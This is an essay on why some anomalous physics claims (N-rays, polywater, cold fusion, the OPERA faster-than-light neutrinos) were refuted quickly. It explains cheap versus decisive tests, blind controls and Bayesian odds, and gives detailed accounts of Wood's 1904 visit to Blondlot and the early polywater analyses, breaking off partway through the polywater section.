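# Why some physics claims were refuted quickly and others were ignored: the role of cheap, decisive tests

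## What makes a test cheap and decisive

Several times since 1900, reputable physicists and chemists have announced discoveries that conflicted with well-established science and turned out not to be real when other scientists checked them. The best-known cases include N-rays, polywater, cold fusion and faster-than-light neutrinos. Each lost nearly all its support within months or a few years of becoming widely known. How quickly this happened depended in large part on what the checks cost and how easily their results could be explained away.

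In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist at the University of Nancy in France, reported a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, almost nobody believed in them a few months after the American physicist Robert Wood published a report on his visit to Blondlot's laboratory, so the claim lasted somewhat under two years. In 1962 the Soviet scientists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Derjaguin described a dense, syrupy form of water, later known as polywater. Eleven years later Derjaguin conceded in the journal *Nature* that impurities accounted for its properties. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed that a small cell at the University of Utah was giving off heat from nuclear fusion at room temperature. Less than four months later, a panel of 22 scientists had drafted a finding that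 the evidence was "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. On 23 September 2011 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that neutrinos appeared to have travelled the 730 km to the OPERA detector in Italy slightly faster than light (CERN, 2011). On 8 June 2012 its research director reported that OPERA and three neighbouring experiments had all measured a speed consistent with that of light.

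"Within months" is a fair description of cold fusion and the neutrinos, but it fits N-rays only if the count starts from Wood's visit, and it does not fit polywater at all. Western scientists took no notice of polywater until Derjaguin presented it at a meeting in England in 1966, and he took another seven years after that to give it up.

The people who made these fringe claims were established scientists. Blondlot belonged to the French Academy of Sciences. Derjaguin directed a surface physics laboratory in Moscow and had helped found the modern theory of colloids. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the OPERA team had brought in measurement specialists to help with its clocks and distances. Their standing probably helped get the claims checked, since physicists will spend a week on a claim from a colleague with Blondlot's record but not on one from a stranger.

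### Cheap tests and decisive tests

A cheap test is one that many independent groups can run soon with the equipment, money and skills they already have. Cold fusion is a clear example. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the Energy Research Advisory Board's final report to the US Department of Energy on the Utah claims, described the apparatus as two electrodes, a battery and a jar of heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen), and noted that many laboratories already had all of it. Scientists around the world began trying to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. The report estimated that Americans had spent several tens of millions of dollars on such experiments by that autumn, so a test that is cheap for each group can still be expensive for a country.

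The N-ray claim was even cheaper to test. One of Blondlot's sources was an ordinary Welsbach gas lamp. In *An Investigation of N-Rays*, Ramsey and Haseman described their attempt to repeat his work. Such attempts mostly took time. In a letter to *Nature*, partly reproduced by Skeptic magazine, Wood wrote of physicists who had spent "days and weeks in fruitless efforts".

The neutrino measurement required a particle accelerator at one end and a large underground detector at the other, so only a few teams in the world could check it. The extra expense was modest for the teams already working beside OPERA under the same mountain, but their check was not a cheap test in the sense used here.

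A test is decisive if each possible result is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and if both sides accept the test as fair. The second condition is easy to underrate. When physicists outside France could not see N-rays, Blondlot and his supporters replied that the critics' eyes were not sensitive enough. After that, further failures in foreign laboratories could do little to persuade believers. Wood avoided this objection by going to Nancy and watching Blondlot himself make the observations with his own apparatus.

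A claimant's acceptance of the test procedure matters more than acceptance of the result. It is best to get that agreement before the test, because a claimant who has seen an unwelcome result can usually find some fault with the procedure. Blondlot willingly demonstrated N-rays and then kept working on them for years, though his colleagues changed their minds.

A cheap test is not always decisive. Any electrochemist could run a cold fusion cell, but one that produced no extra heat settled very little, because the effect's strongest proponents said it came and went for unknown reasons. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel pointed out that a believer could discount any good experiment that found nothing as one that had not worked.

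### Replication, controls, blind tests and systematic error

The simplest standard way to make a check more decisive is replication, which means repeating an experiment closely enough that the original result should reappear if it was real. Scientists often disagree about how close is close enough. In the worst case, which sociologists of science call the experimenter's regress, they trust a result only if the apparatus works, and trust the apparatus only if it gives the right result.

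A control experiment repeats a procedure without the supposed cause to see whether the effect remains. For a cold fusion cell, the natural control is a second cell filled with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium, the supposed fuel. If both cells run equally warm, deuterium fusion is a poor explanation of the warmth.

In a blind test, the observer does not know whether the supposed cause is present. Wood combined a blind test with a control. Blondlot claimed that an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum, which he detected as faint changes of brightness in a darkened room. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot went on reporting the same pattern, although a real spectrum should have vanished. The only expense was Wood's journey, and insensitive eyes could not explain the result because Blondlot himself was the observer.

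A systematic error is a fault in equipment or method that shifts every measurement the same way, so more data does not remove it. The final version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) traced most of the OPERA anomaly to an improperly connected optical cable. The bad connection delayed the clock signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. Averaging more than 15,000 neutrino events made the random error small but did not reduce the delay, which stayed the same throughout the three years of data behind the claim.

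The same case shows a limit of repetition. In autumn 2011 the OPERA team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of particles and found the same early arrival for about twenty neutrinos. CERN said at the time that this ruled out one potential source of systematic error, the timing of the pulses at the Geneva end. The rerun could not reveal the cable fault because the same cable was still in the circuit. A second run with the same equipment checks only the parts the experimenters have changed, which is why CERN kept calling for independent measurements.

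### One example in odds

The difference between a strong test and a weak one is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a physicist hears a startling claim and gives it odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A replication, she thinks, will succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true, and 5% of the time if it is false, through some mistake or contamination. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for using it:

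new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A replication has a 10% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 95% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so one failure cuts the odds that the claim is true from 1:99 to about 1:940. Independent failures at three laboratories cut them to about 1:85,000, which settles the matter for practical purposes.

Suppose instead that the effect is erratic, and a replication succeeds only 20% of the time even if the claim is true. A failure then has a probability of 80% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.84. Ten independent failures cut the odds only to about 1 to 550, and it takes about thirteen to match a single failure against the reliable effect. A dispute over an erratic effect can therefore drag on even if everyone behaves well.

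Claimants who explain away failures by saying that the effect is hard to produce also make each success weaker evidence, though they seldom mention this. For a reliable effect, one success has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, and raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. For an erratic effect, the ratio is only 4, and one success raises the probability to about 4%. The ratio is lower because an erratic effect produces fewer successes while the false positive rate stays at 5%.

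All of these figures assume that the results are independent. If three laboratories buy the same defective palladium, or copy the same faulty way of measuring heat, their findings are closer to one result than to three, and multiplying the ratios would overstate the evidence.

Karl Popper held that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation must count against it. In terms of odds, some result that could actually occur must have a likelihood ratio below one, preferably far below. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, had argued earlier that an experimenter never tests a claim alone. She also relies on auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the detector works, that the sample is pure and that the observer can see a faint glow. When a prediction fails, she cannot tell by logic alone which assumption to give up. In the example, the 90% accounts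 for these assumptions, because it is the chance that the claim's effect appears *and* that everything else is in order. The arguments over insensitive eyes and over cold fusion cells that failed for unknown reasons were both about that number.

### When a test is worth running

A test that could not change what anyone does next is hard to justify on practical grounds. By that standard, a test is worth paying for only if the chance that it changes a decision, times the value of that change, exceeds its cost.

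For the same claim at odds of 1 to 99, a funder who will start a research programme only if the claim is more likely true than false needs two successes from the reliable test. The first raises the probability to 15%, and a second, independent success raises it to about 77%. The chance of two successes in a row is about 1.06%, which includes a 0.81% chance that the claim is true and a 0.25% chance that both successes are flukes. If the programme is worth 10 million dollars to the funder on average, counting the flukes, a 1.06% chance of starting it is worth about 106,000 dollars. The second run happens only if the first succeeds, so the funder could spend nearly 100,000 dollars on each run without expecting to lose money.

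An unlikely claim is still worth testing when the test is cheap and a positive result would be very important. This largely justifies the rush to test cold fusion in 1989. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel was sceptical, but it still wrote that even one short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary.

By the same rule, people should stop replicating a claim at some point. Once three good replications have failed and brought the odds to 1 to 85,000, a success in the fourth would raise them only to about 1 to 4,700, and the funder would still do nothing. A laboratory that declines to run the fourth has reasonably decided that it isn't worth the money, though the claim has not been proved false beyond all doubt. To outsiders, the claim can then look much like one that nobody ever examined.

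### What silence is worth

Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, or very probably false, with an argument or result that addresses the claim itself. Dismissing it means rejecting it in public without such an argument or result. Ignoring it means neither testing it nor replying with an argument. A claim is unresolved if tests or argued replies exist but have not settled it.

Cold fusion at the end of 1989 does not fit clearly into one category. The panel judged the evidence for a new nuclear process unpersuasive and advised against special funding, but it also stated that some of the observations were "not yet invalidated" and was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. Parts of the claim were therefore formally unresolved, although most scientists had decided that cold fusion "was basically dead", as the physicist Peter Hagelstein told Scientific American.

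When defenders of an unpopular claim point out that nobody has refuted it, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely it is that anyone capable tried. Suppose several capable laboratories have taken up a claim, and the probability that somebody publishes a refutation within a year is 80% if the claim is false and 5% if it is true. A year without a refutation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, and raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:99 to about 1:21, which is real support. If instead there is only a 2% chance that any laboratory takes up the claim, the ratio falls to about 1.02 and the odds barely change, to about 1:98.

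A claim gains support from going unrefuted only if people had both the means and the motive to refute it. The means are money, equipment and access. The motive is harder to judge from outside. Researchers earn little credit for showing that an obscure claim is false, and journals do not always publish such results. For example, no Western chemist refuted polywater between 1962 and 1966, but this was not evidence for it, because Western chemists were not investigating it.

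The converse mistake is to count neglect as evidence against a claim. Scientists usually ignore a claim because they think it unlikely, and they may well be right, but the opening odds of 1 to 99 already reflect that judgement. Lowering the odds again because they ignored it counts the same opinion twice. The odds should stay roughly where they started until someone produces an argument or a result that bears on the claim.

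## N-rays, 1903–1904

Experimenters in France, Britain, Germany and the United States looked for N-rays soon after Blondlot first announced them. The dispute went on because those who saw nothing had no way to show that the rays did not exist.

### What Blondlot claimed

At the start of 1903 Blondlot wanted to know whether X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered in 1895, were polarised, meaning that they vibrated in one plane. Henri Becquerel had found radioactivity in 1896 and J. J. Thomson had identified the electron in 1897, so another new kind of ray would have surprised few physicists.

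Blondlot's detector was a tiny electric spark. *"N" Rays* (Blondlot, 1905) describes how he placed the spark gap in the path of the X-rays, turned it in different directions and judged the spark's brightness by eye. The spark looked brightest when it was parallel to the electron beam inside the X-ray tube, and the rays seemed to have no effect when it was at right angles to that beam. He took this as proof of polarisation. He then moved the spark to one side, out of the path of the X-rays, and put a quartz prism in their path. The spark brightened, then faded again when he removed the prism. X-rays were not known to bend in a prism, so in March 1903 he announced that the spark was responding to "a new species of light".

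In May Blondlot reported similar rays from a gas lamp. He enclosed the lamp in a sheet-iron lantern with an aluminium window to block the visible light, and used a quartz lens to focus the rays that passed through the metal. He used the position of the focus to calculate the refractive index of quartz for the rays, a measure of how strongly it bent them. One lens gave 2.93 and another 2.942, though he could place the focus only to within 3 or 4 mm. He also reported three further kinds of ray, with indices of 2.62, 2.436 and 2.29. The rays went through wood, tinfoil and dry cigarette paper, but wet cigarette paper stopped them completely.

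N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, even after an hour, although Blondlot could photograph the spark he used to detect them. Every claim about them therefore rested on small changes in the brightness of an unsteady spark or, in later experiments, of a faintly glowing phosphorescent screen. The observer sat in the dark until his eyes had adapted. The American chemist Irving Langmuir said in his talk *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968) that Blondlot warned observers never to look straight at the source and told them that seeing the effect took great skill. Observers who learned this skill probably also learned when to expect a change.

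Bauer, in *'Pathological Science' is not Scientific Misconduct*, defends Blondlot's trust in his method of watching sparks. Blondlot had used it to show that X-rays travel at the speed of light, and physicists had praised that work, so he had little reason to doubt the method. This is a fair defence of his character but a poor one of the technique. According to the notice at the front of Blondlot's 1905 book, the earlier measurement had really been of N-rays, which he had mistaken for X-rays. If N-rays do not exist, the technique had already given a believable result for something that was not there.

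### A hundred confirmations

Other French scientists took up the rays at once. Augustin Charpentier, professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that nerves and muscles emitted them. Others reported that hardened steel emitted them too, and that chloroform could anaesthetise the steel. Bloch (1986), in *René Blondlot et les rayons N*, put the output at 26 papers by Blondlot and nearly 300 articles by about a hundred other researchers within three years. The French psychologist Henri Piéron, whose study The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) summarised, counted 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. The totals probably differ because the two men used different criteria. Publication grew quickly, from 9 entries on N-rays in the index of the French Academy's journal for the second half of 1903 to 53 for the first half of 1904.

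Most attempts to detect N-rays outside France failed. Lord Kelvin and William Crookes in Britain could not find them, nor could Otto Lummer and Heinrich Rubens in Germany. Rubens was an authority on this kind of invisible radiation, and Blondlot had at first wondered whether N-rays were related to the rays Rubens had discovered.

The Spectator reported a national version of the believers' reply about insensitive eyes, in which only the finer brains of the Latin races could see the effect, while fog had dulled the British and beer the Germans. The reply sounds absurd now, but it weakened the evidence from failed replications. If only a minority of people can see the rays, a failure in Berlin or London is nearly as likely when the rays exist as when they do not. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio close to one and is only weak evidence against the rays, so repeating Blondlot's experiment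 was a cheap test but not a decisive one.

The confirmations were also weak evidence, because each observer knew when the rays were supposed to be on, so a hundred people could all make the same mistake. Observers were supposed to check that they could see a dimly lit sheet of paper by waving a hand in front of it. According to Langmuir, the German physicist Ernst Pringsheim found that people who did not know where the paper was saw the hand just as well when it was behind the paper. They thought they saw their hand because they knew where it was.

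The excuse that only some people's eyes could detect N-rays had a weakness, because those people should have been able to tell when the rays were present without any hint from the experimenter.

### Wood's three hours in Nancy

Robert Wood was an expert in optics at Johns Hopkins University who had failed to see the rays in his own laboratory. He described his visit in a letter dated 22 September 1904, which *Nature* published a week later. *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, by the psychologist Terence Hines, reprints the letter in full. Wood admitted that he had arrived doubtful, though he hoped to be convinced. He stayed for three hours or a little more.

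Wood's hosts began with the spark. An aluminium lens concentrated the rays on it, and ground glass in front spread out its light. A hand placed in the path of the rays was supposed to make the glass dimmer. Wood saw no change, and his hosts, who claimed they could see it, told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then proposed that they watch the glass and call out when he moved his hand into the path, without knowing when to expect it. They never got it right. They called the glass bright and dark by turns while his hand was still, and when he moved it their calls bore no relation to the movement.

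They also showed Wood photographs in which the spark looked brighter with N-rays than without. These were Blondlot's best evidence, since an observer's expectations don't affect how a plate responds to light. Wood explained how the photographs might have gone wrong, but he did not show that they had. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by about 25%. The experimenter also built up the two images in alternate five-second exposures, sliding the plate holder back and forth by hand, and he knew which image was which. If he lingered a quarter of a second longer on one side each time, that image would receive 5% more light. Wood said he felt sure that a joint series of experiments with Rubens and Lummer would find the error.

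In the next experiment, the rays passed through a slit about 3 mm wide in a sheet of wet cardboard, then through an aluminium prism that was supposed to bend them and spread them into a spectrum. To find the bright places in the spectrum, the observer turned a screw to move a line of phosphorescent paint, about half a millimetre wide, across it. The Nancy group said that moving the line less than 0.1 mm was enough to change its brightness.

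Wood objected to the claimed 0.1 mm detail before he touched the apparatus. Rays of any one kind that pass through a 3 mm slit, with no lens to focus them, must land on a patch about 3 mm wide. Patches only 0.1 mm apart overlap almost entirely, so any fine pattern blurs out. The painted line would blur it further, because it was five times wider than the detail it was supposed to pick out. His hosts replied that this was one of the astonishing and inexplicable properties of the rays. The objection needed no apparatus, and any physicist who had read the published widths could have made it without visiting the laboratory.

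Wood wrote only one sentence about removing the prism, saying that taking it away in the dark did not seem to affect the positions of the bright and faint places. He had seen no bright places himself, so the readings must have been someone else's, but he did not say whose they were or how many were taken.

He then asked his hosts to say, from the screen, whether he had set the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. Blondlot and his assistant got it wrong on all three trials. Someone who is guessing will miss three times running with a probability of 1 in 8, while someone who can see the spectrum and is right 95% of the time will do so about once in 8,000. The result was therefore about 1,000 times more likely if they were guessing, and the test took only a few minutes. The Nancy group blamed fatigue, which might well reduce an observer to guessing, but nobody seems to have mentioned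 being tired before the answers came out wrong.

The last demonstrations used a large steel file, which was supposed to give off N-rays. Luminous spots painted on a card supposedly sharpened when the file was brought near. Wood held the file behind his back and moved his arm slightly, and his companion described the same changes. The companion also said that he could read a dim clock face only when the file was near his eyes. This was harder to control because a low gas jet lit the room and the man could see something in front of his face. Wood therefore replaced the file with a placebo, a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the man still saw the clock hands.

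Wood ended by describing a test that would settle the matter in a day. He would make two screens, each with paper sealed by wax between thin aluminium sheets. The paper would be wet in one screen, which would block the rays, and dry in the other, which would let them through. One person would choose a screen for each photograph and record the choice. Another person, who did not know which screen was in use, would take a dozen or more photographs of the spark. If the choice of screen were random each time, someone guessing would sort twelve plates correctly about once in 4,000 attempts. Wood also asked why believers and doubters could not work together. Victor Crémieu and Harold Pender had done so the year before, when physicists disagreed over whether a moving electric charge produces magnetism.

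### What later versions added

Later accounts of why Wood went are more dramatic than his own. Wood wrote that he went because many skilled physicists had failed to find the rays while new papers kept announcing still more remarkable properties. Hines and AIP's *Pipes, Poems, and Physics* (2022) say that *Nature* sent him, and Penny's *The Blondlot Bombshell* (1991) says that a group of physicists chose him at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. These accounts may all be partly true. Wood's letter did not name Blondlot or Nancy, though everyone in the field knew whom he meant.

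The famous detail of the prism in Wood's pocket appears in Langmuir's talk. Langmuir heard the story from Wood, but at least 25 years after the event. According to Penny, Wood put the prism back before the lights came on. The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Blondlot and N-rays* gives a different ending, in which the assistant sees Wood replacing the prism, thinks he is removing it, and then fails to see any rays although the apparatus is complete. That would have been a good control if it happened, but Wood did not mention it in 1904, when he had good reason to.

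The accounts also disagree about who was reading the scale. The American Physical Society names Blondlot, and The Skeptic's Dictionary names his assistant. The difference hardly matters for the argument about eyes, since both men said they could see the rays, but it does affect any judgement of Blondlot, who may have been relying on what his assistant called out.

The physicist Robert Lagemann found nothing in 1977 to support the story that Wood's letter drove Blondlot to madness and death, according to The Skeptic's Dictionary. Blondlot kept his chair for about six years after Wood's visit, wrote a new preface for his electricity textbook in 1927 and died in 1930, aged 81.

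### Does the case rest on a good story?

In *The Theatre of the Blind* (1993), the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore criticised the story of Wood's visit as rhetoric that persuades by the way it is told. Much of this criticism is fair. Wood's letter is one visitor's account of an afternoon's work, and he gave a count for only one of his tests. Readers remember the prism test, which he described most briefly, and later writers have added details that are not in the letter. Wood did not publish the records needed to treat the visit as a clean experiment.

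Bauer also complains that Wood behaved worst in the affair, because he secretly interfered with his hosts' apparatus. Wood did deceive them over the prism and the file. But they failed two tests that they knew about, in which they tried to call out the movements of his hand and to say which way the prism faced. Those failures support the same conclusion without the tricks.

Even if the reader discounts Wood's letter entirely, Kelvin, Crookes, Lummer and Rubens had still failed to detect N-rays. Their failures could be blamed on their eyes, but any French laboratory could test that excuse on its own observers by having a colleague work the apparatus and record the results. According to Penny, French physicists did try experiments like those in Wood's letter, and found nothing. Wood's visit probably brought the end forward by a year or two, but I doubt it changed the outcome.

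### The sealed boxes

Support in France declined over the following year. The historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines quotes, found that the French Academy received only one more paper confirming the rays in the years after Wood's letter.

Blondlot responded by improving his photographic tests. Scientific American's *Photographic Records of the Action of N-Rays* (1905) reported 35 new trials. An assistant listened to the spark through a telephone receiver, and the experimenters rejected any plate if the spark faltered during its exposure. They also exposed the image without N-rays slightly longer than the other, so a longer exposure of the N-ray image could no longer explain the result. All 35 plates showed the effect, 23 of them strikingly, and the magazine concluded that the rays were real.

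These were serious answers to Wood's complaints about timing and flicker. They did not answer his main complaint, because the report describes no step to keep the experimenters from knowing which image was which, and the same people decided which plates to reject. The photographs also weakened the old defence that seeing the effect took sensitive eyes. If it showed up on every plate, Rubens could have found it with a camera.

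In 1905 the *Revue scientifique*, a French science magazine, proposed a simpler test. Someone would seal lead in some boxes and tempered steel in other, identical boxes, and Blondlot or his assistants would say which held the steel. Blondlot had claimed that hardened steel gave off N-rays spontaneously and indefinitely, so if he was right, they should have been able to tell the boxes apart. According to Penny, he did not reply until 1906, and then he refused. In The Spectator's version of his reply, he said that the phenomena were "far too delicate" and that everyone should form their own opinion from their own experiments or from their confidence in other people's.

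After that, papers on N-rays practically ceased. The test never took place, and it could not have been decisive for Blondlot, who would not accept it as fair. His refusal seems to have been decisive enough for his colleagues, who could see that he would not try to tell steel from lead, although he had claimed 35 successes out of 35. According to a retired Nancy assistant who talked with him in 1926, he still believed in the rays then.

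### Pathological science

Langmuir, who had won the Nobel Prize for chemistry in 1932, used N-rays as an example in a talk at the General Electric laboratories in December 1953. He called his subject pathological science, "the science of things that aren't so". He did not mean fraud. He meant honest people who fool themselves, and he thought that such cases shared six symptoms:

1. The cause is barely detectable, and making it stronger does not make the effect any larger.
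2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or needs very many measurements to show up.
3. The claimants report great accuracy.
4. They offer fantastic theories that run against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
6. The share of supporters rises to about half and then falls gradually to nothing.

N-rays closely fit Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science, which he drew partly from the N-ray case. Blondlot gave refractive indices to three or four figures, and his group blamed failed tests on fatigue or insensitive eyes. Langmuir's first symptom is an effect whose size hardly depends on the strength of its cause. As an example, he said that ten bricks, which were supposed to store N-rays from sunlight, gave no stronger an effect than one.

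Langmuir's other main example came from his own experience. In 1929 Bergen Davis and his colleague Barnes, at Columbia University, claimed that alpha particles captured electrons only within certain voltage ranges, each a hundredth of a volt wide. Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen in the dark while an assistant set the voltage. Langmuir gave the assistant a card with a random order for switching the voltage on and off, and Barnes still got the right answers. Then Langmuir noticed that the assistant leaned back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, and that Barnes could see him do it. He told the assistant to keep adjusting the dial whether the voltage was on or off. From then on about half of Barnes's readings were right, as they would be by chance. Barnes immediately said that there must be gas in the tube. Unlike Blondlot, he and Davis reported in print in 1931 that they could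 not reproduce the effect, and they acknowledged that the power of suggestion might have influenced the counts.

Bauer argues that the six symptoms cannot separate bad science from good. Particle physicists extract effects from background noise by taking enormous numbers of measurements. Atomic clocks are claimed to be accurate to ten decimal places or more. Modern cosmology is full of theories that run against experience, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists regularly patch the outlying parts of a theory to protect its core. The writer Richard Rhodes pointed out that the symptoms also fit the discovery of prions, the infectious proteins for which Stanley Prusiner won a Nobel Prize. Bauer notes that nobody has measured how support normally rises and falls, and that sound subjects can boom and fade too.

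Langmuir's list of symptoms of pathological science can't settle whether a claim is false, because true claims can show most of the same symptoms. Physicists claim great accuracy for atomic clocks, as Blondlot did for his refractive indices, but they can check a clock by building a second one and comparing the two. The first symptom, an effect that hardly grows with its cause, comes closest to being evidence, since an imaginary effect has no reason to grow. But some real effects also level off. The list can help a busy physicist decide which claims most need a blind test.

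Langmuir described one case that a blind test did not settle. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to identify chemicals in extremely weak solutions from tiny delays in the way they affected polarised light. Chemists came to distrust the method, and the American Chemical Society decided to take no more papers on it. It then accepted one more, because members of a university faculty had secretly labelled twenty or thirty solutions and Allison had identified every one. Nothing came of the result, and Langmuir could not explain it. One possibility is that information about the solutions leaked to Allison, as happened in Langmuir's own blind test at Columbia until he noticed the leak.

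## Polywater, 1962–1973

Anyone with a microscope could see polywater. Many laboratories made it, and most agreed with the Soviet chemists who first described it that it was thick, dense and hard to freeze, though they disagreed about what was in it. Both sides accepted that a good chemical analysis would answer that question, but for years the samples were too small for most chemists to do one.

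### Water in a hair-thin tube

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist at an institute in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, was studying how liquids behave in very narrow glass tubes, or capillaries. He sealed pure liquids in tubes about 0.003 mm across and left them standing. *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* (Penny, 1990) reports that over a month a second column, about 1.5 mm long and denser than the original liquid, grew at the top of some tubes. Fedyakin published the finding in 1962. Boris Derjaguin, who had studied how liquids change near solid surfaces since the 1930s, soon took over the work in Moscow.

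Derjaguin's group switched to open tubes and cut the wait from a month to a few hours. Manning, Adams and colleagues followed much the same procedure in *Polywater* (1972), a study for the Canadian environment department. They cleaned a quartz or Pyrex tube, drew it out into fine capillaries, put these in a chamber and pumped out most of the air. A supply of water gave off vapour, and they often kept the capillaries a degree or two warmer than the water so that the vapour around them stayed just short of saturation. After some days or weeks, a few capillaries held short columns of liquid. No Canadian run of this kind produced liquid in more than 15% of the capillaries.

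Condensing the liquid from vapour was meant to guarantee its purity, since salts stay behind when water evaporates. Derjaguin and Fedyakin also collected it at relative humidities down to about 93%, where ordinary water should not have condensed. The curved surface of water in a narrow tube helps vapour condense, but in a tube 0.003 mm wide it lowers the humidity needed by less than 0.1%. Derjaguin concluded that he had a more stable kind of water. Dissolved impurities would have the same effect, however, because a salt solution also takes up moisture from unsaturated air. Common salt would have to make up about a tenth of the liquid's weight to keep it from evaporating at 93%. If impurities were the explanation, the method would have yielded liquid only from contaminated tubes, since clean ones would have stayed dry.

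The reported properties varied. Penny gives a freezing point of -30°C, a boiling point of 250°C, a viscosity 15 times that of water and a density 10 to 20% higher. Other accounts put the freezing point at -40°C, the density 40% above water's and the boiling point anywhere from about 200°C to more than 500°C. A pure compound should have one boiling point, so the spread might have raised doubts, but it was not conclusive because Derjaguin thought his samples were mixtures of the new water and ordinary water, in proportions that varied from tube to tube.

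### The West joins in

Derjaguin's laboratories had published ten papers in a small Soviet journal by the time he spoke at Nottingham in 1966. The audience asked him a few polite questions, according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). One listener, Brian Pethica, who directed a Unilever research laboratory in Cheshire, later made some of the liquid. In April 1969 he confirmed several of its properties in *Nature* and warned that nobody could tell whether it was a new form of water or an impure solution until someone made more of the liquid.

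The US Office of Naval Research had noticed the subject in 1968, and in February 1969 it held a conference for American scientists only. Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards, who had been growing the liquid, met Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist at the University of Maryland, at the conference. Lippincott had one of the two microscope spectrometers that then existed, which could record the infrared light absorbed by a tiny sample. The wavelengths absorbed depend on the bonds between the atoms, so the pattern can identify a substance.

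Lippincott and his colleagues published their paper in *Science* on 27 June 1969. They had compared the new liquid's spectrum with those of about 100,000 known substances and found no match. They had also found traces of sodium and silicon, but thought them too slight to matter. In ordinary water, each hydrogen atom sits close to one oxygen atom and is only loosely attracted to the next. They proposed that in the new liquid each hydrogen sat midway between two oxygens, linking the molecules into sheets of hexagons. They called this polymer polywater.

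The failure to find a match was weaker evidence than it looked, because a mixture of several contaminants need not match the entry for any one of them. When *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* (Rothenberg, 1969) reported the claim, two groups trying to make the liquid complained that nobody had used a capillary for more than one sample, which suggested to them that the capillary's surface was releasing something. Lippincott replied that single use had merely been convenient and that he saw no reason why a capillary should not work repeatedly. A run of samples from one tube would have helped to settle the point.

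Newspapers took up the story, and the Cold War heightened interest in it. The Wall Street Journal announced that the United States had "apparently closed the polywater gap". Stromberg's great-nephew, who interviewed him for Slate, writes that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency gave a Boston company $75,000 to mass-produce polywater, and that CIA agents visited Stromberg after Derjaguin had stayed at his house. Lippincott was still reporting to his military sponsor in August 1971 (*Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials*).

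At first, most of this effort went into making polywater again and measuring the same properties. This could not distinguish between the two explanations, because a polymer and a contaminated solution would both give a thick liquid that froze at a low temperature. If each explanation makes a successful replication 90% likely, the likelihood ratio is one, and a hundred successes would not change the odds.

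### Why the analysis took so long

Chemists test whether a liquid is pure water by looking for other elements in it. In 1969 this was routine for a spoonful but nearly impossible for the amount in a capillary. A column of liquid 1.5 mm long in a tube 0.003 mm wide weighs about ten billionths of a gram, so a microgram would take a hundred such columns.

In December 1969 Time's *Unnatural Water* estimated that all the polywater made in the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would fill little more than a thimble. This was probably too high. Stromberg remembered collecting a gram or two with a syringe, but Martin Chaplin, in an assessment for London South Bank University, estimates that the droplets in a typical tube weighed less than a tenth of a microgram, so collecting a gram would have taken more than ten million tubes.

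Manning and colleagues made larger amounts of the liquid by passing water vapour through porous glass. They found that it contained about 0.1% solid matter, of which 5 to 10% was silicon, the main element in glass and quartz besides oxygen. A microgram of the liquid would therefore contain only about a ten-billionth of a gram of silicon. Even with their larger samples, one attempt to detect silicon failed. They made the sample radioactive in a reactor so that they could identify each element by its decay, but radioactive silicon decays quickly and the counter was too far from the reactor. They attributed much of the length of the controversy to the lack of methods for analysing microgram samples.

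Polywater was cheap to make but hard to analyse. *Popular Science* eventually printed instructions for growing it at home, while the instruments that could show what it contained were scarce or still being developed. As a result, researchers published many papers on a substance whose composition nobody had established.

Derjaguin also had a reasonable case that polywater was pure. He pointed out that quartz dissolves in water only to about 0.02%, and that polywater kept its properties when he distilled it, which should have left impurities behind. The Canadian group replied that some silicon and boron compounds distil too, as do silica sols, which are suspensions of very fine silica particles in water.

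### Salt, sweat and silica

Denis Rousseau began work on polywater with the physicist Sergio Porto after reading the *Science* paper. They tried to reproduce Lippincott's Raman spectrum, which is measured from the laser light a sample scatters, but the laser burned their samples to a black char. Water contains no carbon, however its molecules are joined, so the char strongly suggested contamination. They then looked for other elements and found sodium, potassium, calcium and chlorine, but hardly any silicon. Their paper appeared in *Science* on 27 March 1970. Manning and colleagues give the sodium content as 20 to 60%, far more than the traces Lippincott had discounted.

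The believers answered, as Rousseau recalled for Slate, that "their material was clean, and ours was dirty". This had some logic, since Derjaguin could accept every analysis of American polywater and still claim that his own was pure. At a symposium at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, in the spring or early summer of 1970, he told about 300 people that he could not be responsible for other laboratories' bad results. But Lippincott said there that impurities had been a problem in his own laboratory and that he was having trouble repeating his findings, and Stromberg supported him.

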